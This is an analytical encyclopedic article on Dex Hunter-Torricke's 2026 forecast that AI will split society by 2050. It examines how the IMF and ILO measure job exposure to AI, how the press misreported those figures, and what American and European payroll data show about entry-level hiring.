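# Dex Hunter-Torricke's forecast that AI will divide society by 2050

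## The forecast, its author and how it was reported

On 17 February 2026 Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former head of communications at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, published an essay called *Another Future is Possible*. He forecast that AI, on its present course, will divide humanity by the middle of the century into a small elite living in luxury and a majority with permanently worse prospects. People have argued since the first textile mills about whether workers share in what the machines that replace them produce, and Hunter-Torricke expects that most workers will not share in what AI produces unless its course changes.

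Hunter-Torricke expects that by mid-century, "on this trajectory", the world will see something that "goes beyond inequality and begins to look like economic speciation". In biology, speciation is the splitting of one species into two, and he means a gap so wide that the two groups live almost as separate species. In his forecast, AI augments the abilities of an elite, and medical breakthroughs extend their lives. The "global majority" lives alongside them but has permanently lost much of its economic prospects, access to healthcare and political power. He says he does not make this prediction lightly.

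The words "on this trajectory" make the forecast conditional. Hunter-Torricke says elsewhere in the essay that the outcome "is not inevitable" and that the choices behind it are "still largely reversible". He gives societies roughly ten years, until about 2036, to rethink their institutions before the technology moves too fast for them to decide. But he says the bad future "looks like the most likely one" because no major government has his remedies on its agenda. He does not give a probability, or say how large the elite would be or how anyone would measure the majority's losses, so it is hard to say in advance what would prove him wrong.

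Hunter-Torricke expects job losses well before 2050. In a February interview for *Future of AI*, from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, he said AI was already "nibbling away at people's jobs" and that within ten years advanced systems would out-compete "many, many workers".

### The chain of claims

Hunter-Torricke writes that earlier machines replaced particular skills and left workers other jobs to move to, whereas AI is "a general-purpose substitute for cognitive work at every level". He quotes the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who had argued earlier that month that a factory worker could once retrain for office work, but AI is also improving at whatever people might retrain for today. Hunter-Torricke thinks this loss of work to machines, known as displacement, has begun. By his figures, entry-level hiring in the sectors most exposed to AI has fallen by 10% to 15%, as firms favour experienced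 staff who can use the new tools.

He expects much more of it, because he sees the leading systems converging on "something genuinely general". This is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A TIME profile of him defines it more strictly, as AI that surpasses human geniuses at most tasks. He thinks today's estimates of jobs at risk, including those he cites from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), are probably too low because they leave out how far AI will advance over the next decade.

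Displacement would divide a society only if the proceeds stayed with the owners of the machines, and Hunter-Torricke thinks they will. He grants that the productivity gains "will be real" but sees "no automatic mechanism that translates them into broadly shared prosperity". He expects profits to explode as labour costs fall, the workers' share of output to shrink and wealth to gather at the top faster than ever. He wants governments to build such a mechanism, through measures such as taxes on AI companies and cash payments to citizens, but the forecast assumes that they mostly fail to.

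Hunter-Torricke extends his argument from companies to countries using the example of Chinese manufacturing. China spent decades building a lead in automation, he writes, and now produces more than 70% of the world's electric vehicles. He concludes that an early lead in automation grows over time, and he expects the United States and China to build similar leads in the most valuable industries of this century. Countries in the Global South (the poorer countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) had hoped to develop by joining the knowledge economy. In his forecast, they cannot compete with AI-powered services and face "cascading economic collapse". They also depend on AI they did not build and cannot control, and must offer minerals and concessions on trade rules in return for access. The Chinese example only partly supports his conclusion, because it also shows a latecomer passing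 an established leader. China came late to the car industry and, as he notes, has overtaken the European Union as the largest exporter.

Hunter-Torricke gives the least support for his claim that a wide gap would become permanent. He does offer reasons why politics might fail to close it. Middle-class professionals, whom he calls the "ballast" of democratic stability, would lose their career prospects and might turn to demagogues worse than today's. He also thinks that trust in institutions is collapsing and that safety nets are too thin for what is coming, and he says the United States has already used AI surveillance on protesters. These conditions would make recovery harder, but they don't show that a later generation could not recover, and he never explains what would make the loss irreversible after his ten years are up.

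He links this chain of events to climate change and war. He expects AI to make both worse, and they would in turn drive more people from their homes and weaken the institutions that might have responded.

Some of the claims could prove true and others false. AI might displace a great many workers in a country that then taxes the profits and redistributes them, in which case the prediction about jobs would come true but the one about wealth would not. Poorer countries might fall behind even if rich ones shared the gains generously among their own citizens. And if the world is very unequal in 2050, voters might still be able to change that later.

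### A career in communications

Hunter-Torricke grew up in England, the son of a nurse from Malaysia and a refugee from Burma. He studied politics at University College London and then took an MPhil in Russian and East European studies at Oxford (Crowther, 2026, *Meet The Tech Insiders Advising UK Politicians*). His first job was at the United Nations, in the office of Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. In 2011 he moved to Google as its first executive speechwriter, writing for Eric Schmidt and Larry Page. He then spent more than four years at Facebook with Mark Zuckerberg before becoming head of communications at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which he left soon after the 2016 American election.

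From 2020 to 2023 he worked for the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Facebook's parent company, Meta, about what users may post. By October 2023 he was head of global communications and marketing at DeepMind, according to *Welcome Dex Hunter-Torricke* (2023), a notice from Cambridge University's ThinkLab announcing his visiting fellowship. A later speaker biography, TechWorks' *Dex Hunter-Torricke*, credits him with launching Gemini, Google's family of AI models, presumably a reference to the launch publicity.

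Hunter-Torricke writes in the essay that he left Big Tech in October 2025, but TIME dates his decision to leave DeepMind to October 2024 and reports that a year-long noncompete period followed, during which he planned to write a book. Both dates could be right if he stopped work around the end of 2024 and his obligations ended the next autumn. In that case, what he knew of DeepMind's unreleased systems was probably more than a year old when he published the forecast, which is a long time in AI.

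He then joined the board of HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, as a non-executive member. His initial three-year term began on 1 October 2025, according to the Treasury's *Chancellor enhances Treasury Board by introducing cutting-edge technology expertise* (2025). Non-executive members oversee the department's work, and advise and challenge it, but do not set its policy. The forecast is his own view, not the Treasury's.

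Hunter-Torricke founded and leads the Center for Tomorrow, which launched on the same day as the essay. It is a nonprofit based in Britain that plans to research AI's effects on society and run leadership programmes. It accepts no money from Big Tech companies. TIME reports that some of its seed funding comes from Tom Hunter, a wealthy businessman whose niece Hunter-Torricke married in 2019. Hunter-Torricke would not disclose the amount. TIME judged the Center's programme to be, for now, "mostly a plan to make a plan", and Hunter-Torricke acknowledges in the essay that he does "not have the answers".

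### How far to trust him

TIME was also sceptical of Hunter-Torricke himself. He spent more than a decade helping technology companies tell stories that he now calls misleading, and he belongs to the wealthy elite he criticises. He kept quiet about his concerns for years, then voiced them just as he was launching a nonprofit and considering a run for Parliament. He signed a non-disclosure agreement that he intends to keep, and he avoids questions about what he saw inside DeepMind, so he is not a whistleblower. TIME observed that turning from spokesman to critic is a familiar way to start the next stage of a career.

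Hunter-Torricke rejects this. He grants that he worked for "terrible people" but asks whether the public would not want someone "who understands how they operate". He makes an exception for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, whom he calls "very responsible as a leader". (Hassabis has since moved from chief executive to chairman, a change announced on 5 August 2026, according to Fortune's *The End of an Era at Google DeepMind* (2026).) A DeepMind spokesperson declined to give TIME a quote for publication but disputed his central charge, saying the company has always given a balanced account of AI's risks and benefits.

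His experience does make him a useful witness to what the people in charge were thinking about. His claim that "there is no plan" draws on nearly two decades of meetings, and he illustrates it with stories. He told TIME that on a flight to the UN General Assembly in 2015, Zuckerberg asked him what exactly the UN was. In the essay, he says an unnamed European political leader recently asked him to explain what an AI agent is (a program that carries out tasks on its own). These are one man's recollections, and others may have been making a plan in meetings he did not attend, but few people who write about AI and inequality have had his access to those in charge.

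The forecast depends on how completely machines can replace workers, how income divides between wages and profits, and how poor countries grow. These are questions for economists, and neither Hunter-Torricke's degrees nor his jobs trained him in them. He does not claim private knowledge that would make up for this. His essay uses public evidence, such as the IMF's figures and the plans of four American technology companies to spend up to $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Because readers can check an argument from public evidence, his motives matter less than TIME's doubts might suggest, though they do affect how far to believe his stories about executives.

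Other insiders read the same evidence differently. Crowther also interviewed Martha Lane-Fox, co-founder of the travel site Lastminute.com and chair of a taskforce on AI and jobs for the mayor of London. She does not believe in a "jobs apocalypse" and said, "We don't know enough."

### From essay to headline

Newspapers reported on the essay within days, but the coverage left out some of its qualifications. Briefly's *AI will create a tiny elite as the rest suffer* summarises a Daily Mail report. Its headline uses "will" and omits both "on this trajectory" and the mid-century date, although the passage quoted underneath includes them. The headline also calls Hunter-Torricke an "ex-Google boss". On 20 February, Market Realist's *Ex-Google chief warns about major damage that AI can inflict* (2026), which also drew on the Mail, called him a "chief", though he ran a communications department.

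Hunter-Torricke's forecast applies only if the current trajectory continues, a condition the headline omits. If governments taxed AI profits heavily in the 2030s and no great division followed, the headline would be wrong, but his forecast would not be refuted, because the trajectory would have changed.

The IMF figure was reported less accurately. Hunter-Torricke writes in the essay that 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in the Global South are "vulnerable to displacement". Market Realist kept the 60% but left out the advanced economies. Geo News' *Former Google insider warns AI could lead to global disaster* then said that, according to IMF data, AI could automate up to 60% of jobs worldwide. The IMF's worldwide estimate is almost 40%, as Inter Press Service's *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State* (2026) correctly reports, and it counts jobs that AI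 will affect, a much broader category than jobs it will automate. Hunter-Torricke's own wording had already gone some way towards blurring that difference. City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings* was more careful, keeping "on this trajectory" and applying the 60% to advanced economies only.

TIME also ran a short version of the story in its print issue of 9 March 2026. In that version, Perrigo (2026), writing in *In the Loop*, focused on the job losses and geopolitical upheaval that Hunter-Torricke expects within ten years. The mid-century forecast dates from the February essay.

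He has since continued to discuss the subject but has added little detail to the forecast. He spoke to Crowther mostly about countries such as Britain, which he thinks should pool their computing power and align their rules to avoid becoming "digital vassals" of the United States and China. Research Live's *We are entering ‘the most disruptive moment in history’* reports that he described the next decade that way, then called himself an optimist because people can choose differently.

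## What the IMF's job figures measure and whether they are too low

Hunter-Torricke took his job figures, 60% for advanced economies and 40% for the Global South, from remarks by IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The figures were already two years old, and they were not counts of jobs at risk.

### From a staff note to Davos

Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Gen-AI*, a discussion note for the IMF, that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and almost 40% of jobs worldwide are highly exposed to AI. Exposure is the degree to which AI can do, or help with, the work in an occupation. It does not show whether workers will gain from AI or lose their jobs to it. The IMF publishes such notes to encourage debate, and they present their authors' views, not the Fund's.

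Georgieva began citing both figures immediately, in a January 2024 interview with the news agency AFP, carried by eNCA. AFP pointed out that only half of the affected jobs would be harmed. In a speech in Zurich that May, covered by Fortune (2024), she likened AI's effect on work to a tsunami. She repeated the comparison and the figures in Davos on 23 January 2026. Arise News quotes her as expecting AI to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed", and 40% globally. According to iTiger's *At Davos, IMF Chief Georgieva*, she put the share in low-income countries at 25% to 26%, which also matches the 2024 note.

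Some reports kept her meaning better than others. Bove (2026), in *‘Wake up, AI is for real.’*, explained that roughly half of the exposed workers could benefit. A day later, Fortune (2026) wrote that AI could "transform or eliminate" 60% of jobs in advanced economies, which left out the jobs AI could enhance. Hunter-Torricke's phrase "vulnerable to displacement" leaves out both the enhanced and the transformed jobs.

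AI improved enormously between January 2024 and January 2026, yet the figures did not move. The explanation lies in how the economists calculated them.

### Scoring exposure

Cazzaniga and colleagues started from an index of American occupations and did not test any AI systems. The index, from *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* by Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), links ten applications of AI to 52 human abilities.

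The applications come from a list kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They are strategy games such as chess, real-time video games, image recognition, image generation, answering questions about images, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and the recognition of instrumental music. The abilities, which range from oral comprehension to static strength, come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

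Felten and colleagues then asked gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk how closely each application relates to each ability, and turned the answers into scores between 0 and 1. For oral comprehension, for example, translation scored 0.89 and image recognition scored 0.37. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores, so it can range from 0 to 10.

An occupation's exposure is a weighted average over the abilities it uses:

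exposure of an occupation = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

Here A is the exposure of an ability, L is how prevalent the ability is in that occupation, and I is how important it is. Suppose a job used only two abilities, with exposures of 6 and 2, and the first carried three times the weight of the second. The job's exposure would be (6 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ 4, or 5. For a chief executive, oral comprehension carries a lot of weight, while static strength carries none because its prevalence is zero.

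The division stops a job from scoring highly just because it calls for many abilities. Without it, surgeons would rank third among all occupations and physicists fourth. But physicists rely mostly on cognitive abilities, which are most related to AI, while surgeons also need physical and sensory ones.

Felten and colleagues write that they did not try to measure whether AI replaces labour or assists it, so the result does not show what happens to the worker.

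### Scoring complementarity

In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) tried to fill that gap with a second index. It measures complementarity, or how likely an exposed job is to keep its human worker, with AI as an aid. All five researchers later co-wrote the 2024 note.

Pizzinelli and colleagues asked where a society would be reluctant to let AI work unsupervised, and where AI would need costly machinery to work at all. They used their own judgement to choose 11 of the 57 features of work settings described in O*NET, and added a measure of how much preparation a job requires. They grouped these into six components.

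| Component | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face contact; public speaking |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes; responsibility for other people's health |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors; physical closeness to other people |
| Criticality | Serious consequences of errors; freedom to make decisions; frequent decisions |
| Routine | Little existing automation; unstructured work |
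| Skills | Long education, training and experience |

They averaged the features within each component, then averaged the six components and divided by 100. Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest score, 0.31, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest, 0.78. The median is 0.58.

Hunter-Torricke would dispute the skills component most. Pizzinelli and colleagues reason that professions with long training can add AI to the curriculum, so their members will learn to work with it. Hunter-Torricke expects AI to replace cognitive work "at every level", in which case long training would not protect them. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of features is a judgement, though they found that no single component dominates the result.

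### The cut at the median

Both indices only rank occupations against each other. To count workers in the high and low groups, Cazzaniga and colleagues had to choose a cutoff, and they used the median occupation on each index.

The economists classify an occupation as highly exposed if its exposure is above the median. They then divide the highly exposed occupations into those with high and low complementarity. They leave the low-exposure occupations as a single group because AI affects too little of the work in them for complementarity to matter much. Finally, they count the workers in each group using employment data for 142 countries from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

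The second index separates judges from clerical workers, although both jobs are highly exposed to AI. Judges are exposed because AI has become good at analysing text. But a judge's errors can ruin lives, and Cazzaniga and colleagues think society is currently unlikely to let unsupervised AI make rulings. They expect AI to make judges more productive. Clerical workers have less of this protection, so AI is more likely to take over their main tasks, which would reduce demand for clerks and hold down their pay. Judges are safer because people want a human to decide, and nothing in the calculation shows that AI is worse at a judge's work than at a clerk's.

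These are the shares of employment in each group:

| Economies | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Poorer countries are less exposed because they have fewer office jobs. Almost 70% of British workers are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 26% in India, where most people work in farming, crafts or elementary jobs. But a smaller share of poorer countries' exposed jobs is shielded. Low-complementarity jobs make up 69% of exposed jobs in low-income countries, compared with 55% in advanced economies. The low-complementarity share of employment also varies widely among advanced economies, from about 26% to 46%.

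Whether AI divides society depends partly on who holds these jobs. Cazzaniga and colleagues looked at six countries in detail and found that the low-complementarity jobs are spread fairly evenly from the poorest earners to the richest, while the high-complementarity jobs are concentrated near the top. If the index is right, workers at all income levels risk losing work to AI, but high earners are more likely to gain from it. This finding supports Hunter-Torricke's argument better than the 60% figure does, but he doesn't mention it.

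Pizzinelli and colleagues place surgeons in the low-exposure half, but the 2024 note lists them with lawyers and judges as highly exposed, possibly because its broader occupational groups combine surgeons with other doctors. The note also treats everyone in an occupation alike, but a lawyer who cannot use AI might lose work to one who can, even in a job with high complementarity.

The economists themselves had raised a more basic objection in an earlier paper. Pizzinelli and colleagues warned there that the exposure index only compares occupations with each other and is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers. They added that trying to produce one "would not be prudent at this stage". The note with the 60% figure came out about three months later.

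### What the essay changed

Hunter-Torricke's phrase "vulnerable to displacement" most closely fits jobs with high exposure to AI and low complementarity, which make up 33% of employment in advanced economies. His 60% is nearly twice as large because it also includes workers with high exposure and high complementarity, such as judges. AI is more likely to replace the main tasks in the 33% than in other exposed jobs, but the effect could be slower wage growth instead of dismissal, so the figure is not a count of jobs that will disappear.

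His second figure, 40%, is the one Georgieva gave for the world, but he applies it to the Global South. The 2024 note also gives 40% for emerging economies, a group that includes China, India and Brazil but also Poland and Russia. For low-income countries, which are just as much a part of the Global South, it gives 26%. His 40% is therefore too high for the Global South as a whole, even as a measure of exposure. Counting only the low-complementarity group, the figures would be 24% for emerging economies and 18% for low-income ones.

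Still, Bove reports Georgieva saying that AI is eliminating the tasks that usually make up entry-level jobs, and that the middle class will "inevitably" be affected. She called the unregulated, market-driven spread of AI her "biggest worry". Hunter-Torricke conveyed her concern fairly well, but the phrase "vulnerable to displacement" wrongly suggests that she or the economists estimated how many jobs AI would eliminate.

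### Would better AI raise the figures?

Hunter-Torricke thinks the figures "low-ball the true impacts", and he is right that they don't account for future improvements in AI. Cazzaniga and colleagues call their framework static and consider it more useful for the short to medium term. They also leave out AI combined with robots, which could affect many of the manual jobs they class as having low exposure.

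The index is also based on old AI. Felten and colleagues chose applications in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation had recorded progress since 2010, and they noted that its tracking project had been less active since 2017. The list does not include writing code or carrying out a long project without help. They covered only what they called narrow AI, because software that can think and act on its own did "not yet exist".

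Today's AI agents can carry out whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

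That is a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months, and it is much better evidence about replacement than the exposure index because it compares AI's finished work with a professional's. It strongly supports Hunter-Torricke's premise that estimates based on older AI go out of date quickly. It is a limited guide to jobs, though, because a freelancer is given a brief and finishes when the work is delivered, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs doing and deal with the results afterwards. Remote projects also exclude physical work. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most of the projects, and two other strong models in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 21%.

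But none of this would raise the 60%. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, every exposure score would double, and so would the median. The same occupations would still be above the median, with the same people working in them. The figure could therefore be 60% with much weaker AI or with AI that does everything. It could change if occupations swapped places in the ranking or if people moved into different kinds of work, but about half of all occupations would always count as highly exposed. The 60% shows that workers in rich countries are concentrated in the half of occupations most related to AI.

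Better AI could instead change what happens to the people inside the 60%. Complementarity depends partly on people not trusting AI to work alone, and Pizzinelli and colleagues expected that distrust to fade as the technology became more accurate. They built this possibility into a version of the exposure score that allows for complementarity:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − w × (θ − 0.31))

In this formula, θ is the occupation's complementarity score, and 0.31 is the lowest score of any occupation. The weight w sets how much protection complementarity still gives. When w is 1, the protection is at full strength, so an occupation with the median score of 0.58 keeps 73% of its original exposure, and the maxillofacial surgeons, with 0.78, keep 53%. If w falls to 0.5, those figures rise to about 87% and 77%. At zero there is no protection, and the judge is as easy to replace as a clerk with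 the same exposure.

If w were zero, the method would not distinguish the shielded 27% of workers in advanced economies from the other 33%, and all 60% would be "vulnerable to displacement", in the essay's words. Hunter-Torricke's sentence could therefore be defended as a forecast that human oversight will stop protecting jobs. But he would need to argue for that forecast, and he instead presents the claim as something Georgieva said.

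Some of the protection will probably weaken. If AI makes fewer serious errors, there is less reason to have a person check every decision, and if agents can handle loosely defined projects, unstructured work is less protected. Protection that comes from law or custom may last longer. A country can require a human judge however good the software becomes, and Pizzinelli and colleagues note that social norms could also become stricter if AI proves unreliable or provokes a backlash. The protection of outdoor and hands-on work depends on progress in robotics, which the Remote Labor Index does not test. It seems reasonable to expect w to fall by 2036, but for it to reach zero by then would take large changes in law as well as technology.

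### Exposure is not a forecast of losses

Even if AI became able to do everything in the exposed jobs, the number of people who lost work would still depend on how employers and customers responded. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief that compares the main exposure measures, advises that they "should not be used to forecast job losses".

A high exposure score can go with stable or even growing employment. A firm has little reason to automate a task if the system costs more than the wages it saves, and exposure scores don't include wages or prices. When automation makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the firm may end up needing more people. New technologies have also created new kinds of work, which no list of today's tasks can include.

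Exposure figures can also be too low, because AI could remove jobs by making a whole process unnecessary, without doing any of the tasks in it. The brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work when offices stopped using typewriters. An exposure index would have rated them as safe, because nobody built a robot to clean typebars and align keys.

The measures also differ on which workers are exposed. A well-known 2017 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne found the greatest risk in low-paid jobs. The ILO brief reports that their scores have a correlation with wages of −0.56, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the correlation for the method of Felten and colleagues is +0.54. Frey and Osborne had asked machine-learning experts what computers could automate, and the experts assumed that most creative, social and non-routine cognitive work would stay out of reach.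 Generative AI has since proved the experts wrong about writing and analysis. This is a good precedent for Hunter-Torricke's complaint, because progress did overtake Frey and Osborne's estimate.

### The ILO's own count

The ILO has its own exposure index, and its count of exposed jobs can rise as AI improves. Its researchers built the first version in 2023, mostly by having OpenAI's GPT-4 rate how far AI could perform each task in an occupation. For the 2025 version, they worked with Poland's National Research Institute and combined AI ratings with a survey of workers and a review by experts. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers sort the exposed occupations into four bands.

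Some of the scores differ surprisingly from the IMF's ranking. A European University Institute staff blog picked out several from the 2025 edition. Executive secretaries score 0.54, as one might expect, but economists score slightly higher, at 0.55. Lawyers, who are highly exposed in the IMF's ranking, score only 0.36.

In *Generative AI and jobs* (May 2025), Gmyrek and colleagues found that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and that 3.3% are in the highest exposure band. The share with any exposure is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. Women are more exposed than men, largely because more of them do clerical work. In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's are in the highest band.

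These shares are much lower than the IMF's 60% and 26%, but the two sets of figures do not really conflict. The ILO considered only generative AI and counted only jobs that reached a minimum level of exposure, while the IMF economists counted every occupation with above-median exposure. The ILO researchers also expect most exposed jobs to change rather than disappear, because most occupations still include tasks that need a person. Even so, the headline of UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) put the threat before that qualification.

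Hunter-Torricke's complaint applies much better to the ILO's 3.3% than to the IMF's 60%. The ILO's scores are estimates of what generative AI could do, and its researchers made them months before the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. The 2025 revision already raised the scores of some highly digital professional and technical jobs, as AI became better at specialised work. A new count based on the models of late 2026 would probably put many more jobs in the upper bands.

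## What has happened to jobs so far

Exposure scores do not show whether anyone has lost work to AI, so economists have turned to payrolls, surveys and job advertisements. This evidence can test two claims Hunter-Torricke made in February 2026: that displacement "has already begun", and that entry-level hiring in sectors exposed to AI has cooled by 10% to 15%. Young people trying to enter exposed occupations have had a bad few years, especially in the United States, while employment among older workers has held up. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

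### Where the 10% to 15% comes from

Hunter-Torricke gives no source for his range. It probably comes from a study of American payrolls by three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, first published in August 2025. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Journalists repeated the figure, sometimes inaccurately. Tom's Hardware, for example, reported it as a 13% drop in junior job listings in the headline of *AI is eating entry-level coding and customer service roles*. IMF economists quoted it correctly in a note of January 2026, the month of the Davos remarks that Hunter-Torricke cites.

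*Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025), by Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, reported that a 10-point rise in exposure to AI was associated with 11% lower demand for entry-level staff.

If he did use the Stanford figure, he changed its meaning, because it measures employment (the number of people in jobs) rather than hiring (the number who start them). Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff and normally replaces the 40 who leave each year. If it hires only 30, its hiring falls by 25% but its junior employment falls by 10%. A 13% fall in employment could therefore go with a much larger fall in hiring. The figure was also out of date by the time he wrote, because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had raised it to 16% in November (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025).

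A few weeks after the essay, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported a drop in actual hiring that was within Hunter-Torricke's range of 10% to 15%. The rate at which 22-to-25-year-olds start jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% from its level before AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. The researchers found no statistically significant rise in unemployment among workers in those fields. His range was therefore a fair rough estimate for young Americans, though he doesn't specify a country or age group.

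### Young workers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of the Stanford study, uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any time. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could help with each task. They then compared employment across the groups, age by age, from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

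Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both had started at 100, they would now stand at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. This 19% is the study's new headline figure. The same calculation gave 15% on data to July 2025, so the gap grew by four points in eleven months. (The earlier 13% and 16% came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they do not form a series with the 19%.)

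Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, rose by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of jobs. Across all ages, employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is "no evidence of widespread, economy-wide job displacement".

Young workers in the most exposed occupations lost ground because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The economists found that the rate of separations, meaning all departures from a job, had fallen for these workers by at least as much as for young workers in the least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note some contrary evidence from California, where another team found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

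Whether displacement has begun therefore depends partly on whether it includes people whom firms never hired. It seems reasonable to include them, because a graduate whom a firm would have hired if software were not doing the work has missed out on a job, even though layoff statistics don't include her. But Hunter-Torricke's essay also describes middle-income workers as "training their AI replacements right now", and there is no sign in the payroll data that firms have replaced such workers in large numbers.

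The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works on it with the model (collaboration), and Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these classifications to occupations. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The effect shrank steadily with age and had almost vanished by age 50. Collaborative use was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. The economists suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates offer, but complements knowledge that comes from experience. This fits Hunter-Torricke's remark that firms prefer experienced staff who can use the tools.

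Pay has barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI at any age, and starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. Their data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so some changes in pay could be hidden. Employers may also find it easier to stop recruiting than to cut wages.

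### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms had also hired far too many people during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Either change could have hurt young office workers even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth.

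| Adjustment for differences in | Relative growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 |
| How often vacancies offer remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote vacancies together | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also remained when the economists left out computer occupations and then technology firms, so over-hiring in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation.

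Education is a much more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the −8.0 in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so it is hard to tell whether AI reduced the demand for graduates or something else did, such as pandemic disruption to their schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that education may be the channel through which AI works, in which case adjusting for it removes part of the effect they want to measure. They also found a gap among occupations that employ few graduates, which one would not expect if the cause lay in universities.

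Their records from before ChatGPT give another reason for doubt. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline only cancelled the boom, returning exposed occupations to their old relative position by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, though it should have stopped if the end of the boom were the whole explanation.

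Government records show a similar pattern in hiring. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries dropped abruptly around the release of ChatGPT, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. By Tucker's estimate, monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025. Neither interest rates nor AI easily explains such a sudden drop, because rates had already been rising for months and very few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks of its release. In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) defended their own results against both objections in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, arguing that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much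 more.

It is less certain that the 19% applies to the whole country. ADP's clients are larger than the typical American firm, and the study's sample contains more exposed jobs than the economy does. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large official survey of households, they found a gap of 2.2 points instead of 13.2, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than unexposed ones. Some young people may have found work at employers outside ADP's records.

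Young workers in Europe have had similar trouble. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) found that early-career employment shrank after 2022 in both the United States and the European Union. Before any adjustment for shocks to particular firms, the relative falls were larger in more exposed groups. In the Netherlands, Rabobank economists found that the number of 15-to-24-year-olds employed in the most exposed occupations fell by more than 13% between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, while it rose by 3% in other occupations. The Belgian AI company ML6, which reports the Dutch figures, considers the similarity between countries a strong sign that the change is structural. But European central banks also raised interest rates in 2022, and European firms went through the same pandemic, so the similarity doesn't rule out those causes.

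### Little change in the wider economy

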